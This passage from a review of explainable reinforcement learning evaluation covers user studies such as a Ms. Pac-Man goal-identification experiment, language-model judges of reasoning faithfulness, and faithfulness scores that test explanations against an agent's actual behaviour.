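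The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature, such as glucose for diabetes. The language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text, while the score of the method that tested its claims stayed at about 0.70. The same problem would arise with the pole-balancing agent, because a language model could use its general knowledge of how to balance a pole to write the false explanation without observing the agent.

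### What people can do with an explanation

Human studies are still uncommon in this field. Saulières examined 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning from the literature up to 2024. Only 55 (23%) ran a user study, and only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method. Saulières also found no unified way of comparing methods and called for more varied measures of each type of explanation.

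When researchers do involve people, they often ask only whether an explanation seems clear or satisfying. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that such answers show people's opinions but not whether the explanation serves its purpose. The answers may also depend on how the researchers word the questions and who takes part. The Mean RESP studies had this limitation.

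Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation. For debugging, researchers could test whether people can predict the agent's next action, its overall goal or its next sub-goal, and whether they can say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For teamwork, researchers could measure the team's results and how often its members get in each other's way.

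Each task has drawbacks. A prediction of the next action is easy to check, but people may guess the action, and it reveals little about a plan that takes thousands of steps. This task also rules out explanations that mention the action. Predicting a goal requires several agents trained with different rewards, and there is no agreed definition of a sub-goal. In the pole example, only a question about changes, such as whether the agent would still push right if the arrow pointed left, would expose the false explanation.

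The two researchers also advise including a group that receives no explanation, which the RACCER user study lacked.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, put the goal task into practice with 100 people. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw an explanation and chose the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. These were the average scores:

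- **53.0%** with a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its training
- **34.9%** with a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps
- **28.7%** with a sentence stating its next action
- **22.5%** with a saliency map

People's ratings of their understanding did not match these scores well. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding 3.56 with the video and 3.50 with the sentence, although they gave nearly twice as many correct answers with the video. The reward forecast had the lowest rating, 3.01, but the second-highest score. With saliency maps, people felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those 188 were right. For all four goals, their most common answer was wrong.

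Confidence predicted accuracy better with the video, where people were right 31% of the time when they felt unconfident and 60% of the time when they felt very confident. But users cannot tell from their confidence alone which kind of explanation they have.

Watching an agent chase ghosts may reveal its goal without revealing what it responds to, so the video's success does not show that it revealed the causes of the agent's decisions. The reward forecast did well mainly for the agent trying to lose a life, because only that agent had negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance.

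The study had no group without explanations. But the sentence stating the next action is a reasonable substitute, and Gyevnar and Towers had suggested using such descriptions as a baseline. Each person answered only four questions per method, and some said they found the survey or the explanations confusing. Towers and colleagues would include more questions and attention checks if they ran the study again.

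### Language-model judges

Language models cost less than human participants, and several evaluations, including that of AXIS, use them as judges. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well three models from 2025, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, check reasoning. They took 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems and rewrote one step in the middle of each so that it no longer followed from the steps before it.

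When the researchers pointed out the step to check, the judges rejected 83% to 95% of the faulty steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected the most, but it also rejected 30% of the original, correct steps, compared with 10% to 11% for the other judges. Finding the error in a complete solution was harder. The judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the faulty solutions but named the right step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the sound solutions.

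False alarms at this rate matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 solutions contain a faulty step. At these rates, o4-mini, the best of the three judges, would flag about 9 of the faulty solutions and 36 of the 90 sound ones, so four out of five warnings would be false.

The judges also scored completeness too highly when steps were missing. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the average completeness scores were still 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4, compared with a reference score of 2.2. That reference score came from GPT-4.1 with access to the full solution, not from a person. The researchers used only one prompt per task, and better prompts or newer models might improve the results.

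Mittal and Arike call a step causally faithful if it follows logically from the earlier ones, so even a perfect judge of this kind would not test what caused an answer. For example, "The pole is leaning right, so I should push right" would pass, even though the agent is following the arrow.

Human labels have a similar limitation. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts read more than 1,000 reasoning traces and labelled each as faithful or unfaithful. They agreed closely after discussing difficult cases, but they could not observe the models' internal reasoning, so they relied on signs in the text, most often a skipped step. Trace-editing tests agreed poorly with these labels, as described earlier, but this does not show which was wrong.

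The experts judged 185 traces with correct answers to be unfaithful and 189 with wrong answers to be faithful, so checking the answer does not replace checking the reasoning.

In the Crafter evaluation, a language model also rated how informative and relevant the explanations were. The methods that used a language model all scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for informativeness and at least 0.98 for relevance, but their rates of correct predictions ranged from 14% to 46%. The ratings therefore gave almost no indication of which explanations were faithful.

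The faithfulness score depends less on the language model's judgment, because running the policy shows whether the model's predictions are right. When Kim and colleagues used a smaller model to write the predictions, the scores fell, but the method that tested its claims still scored highest.
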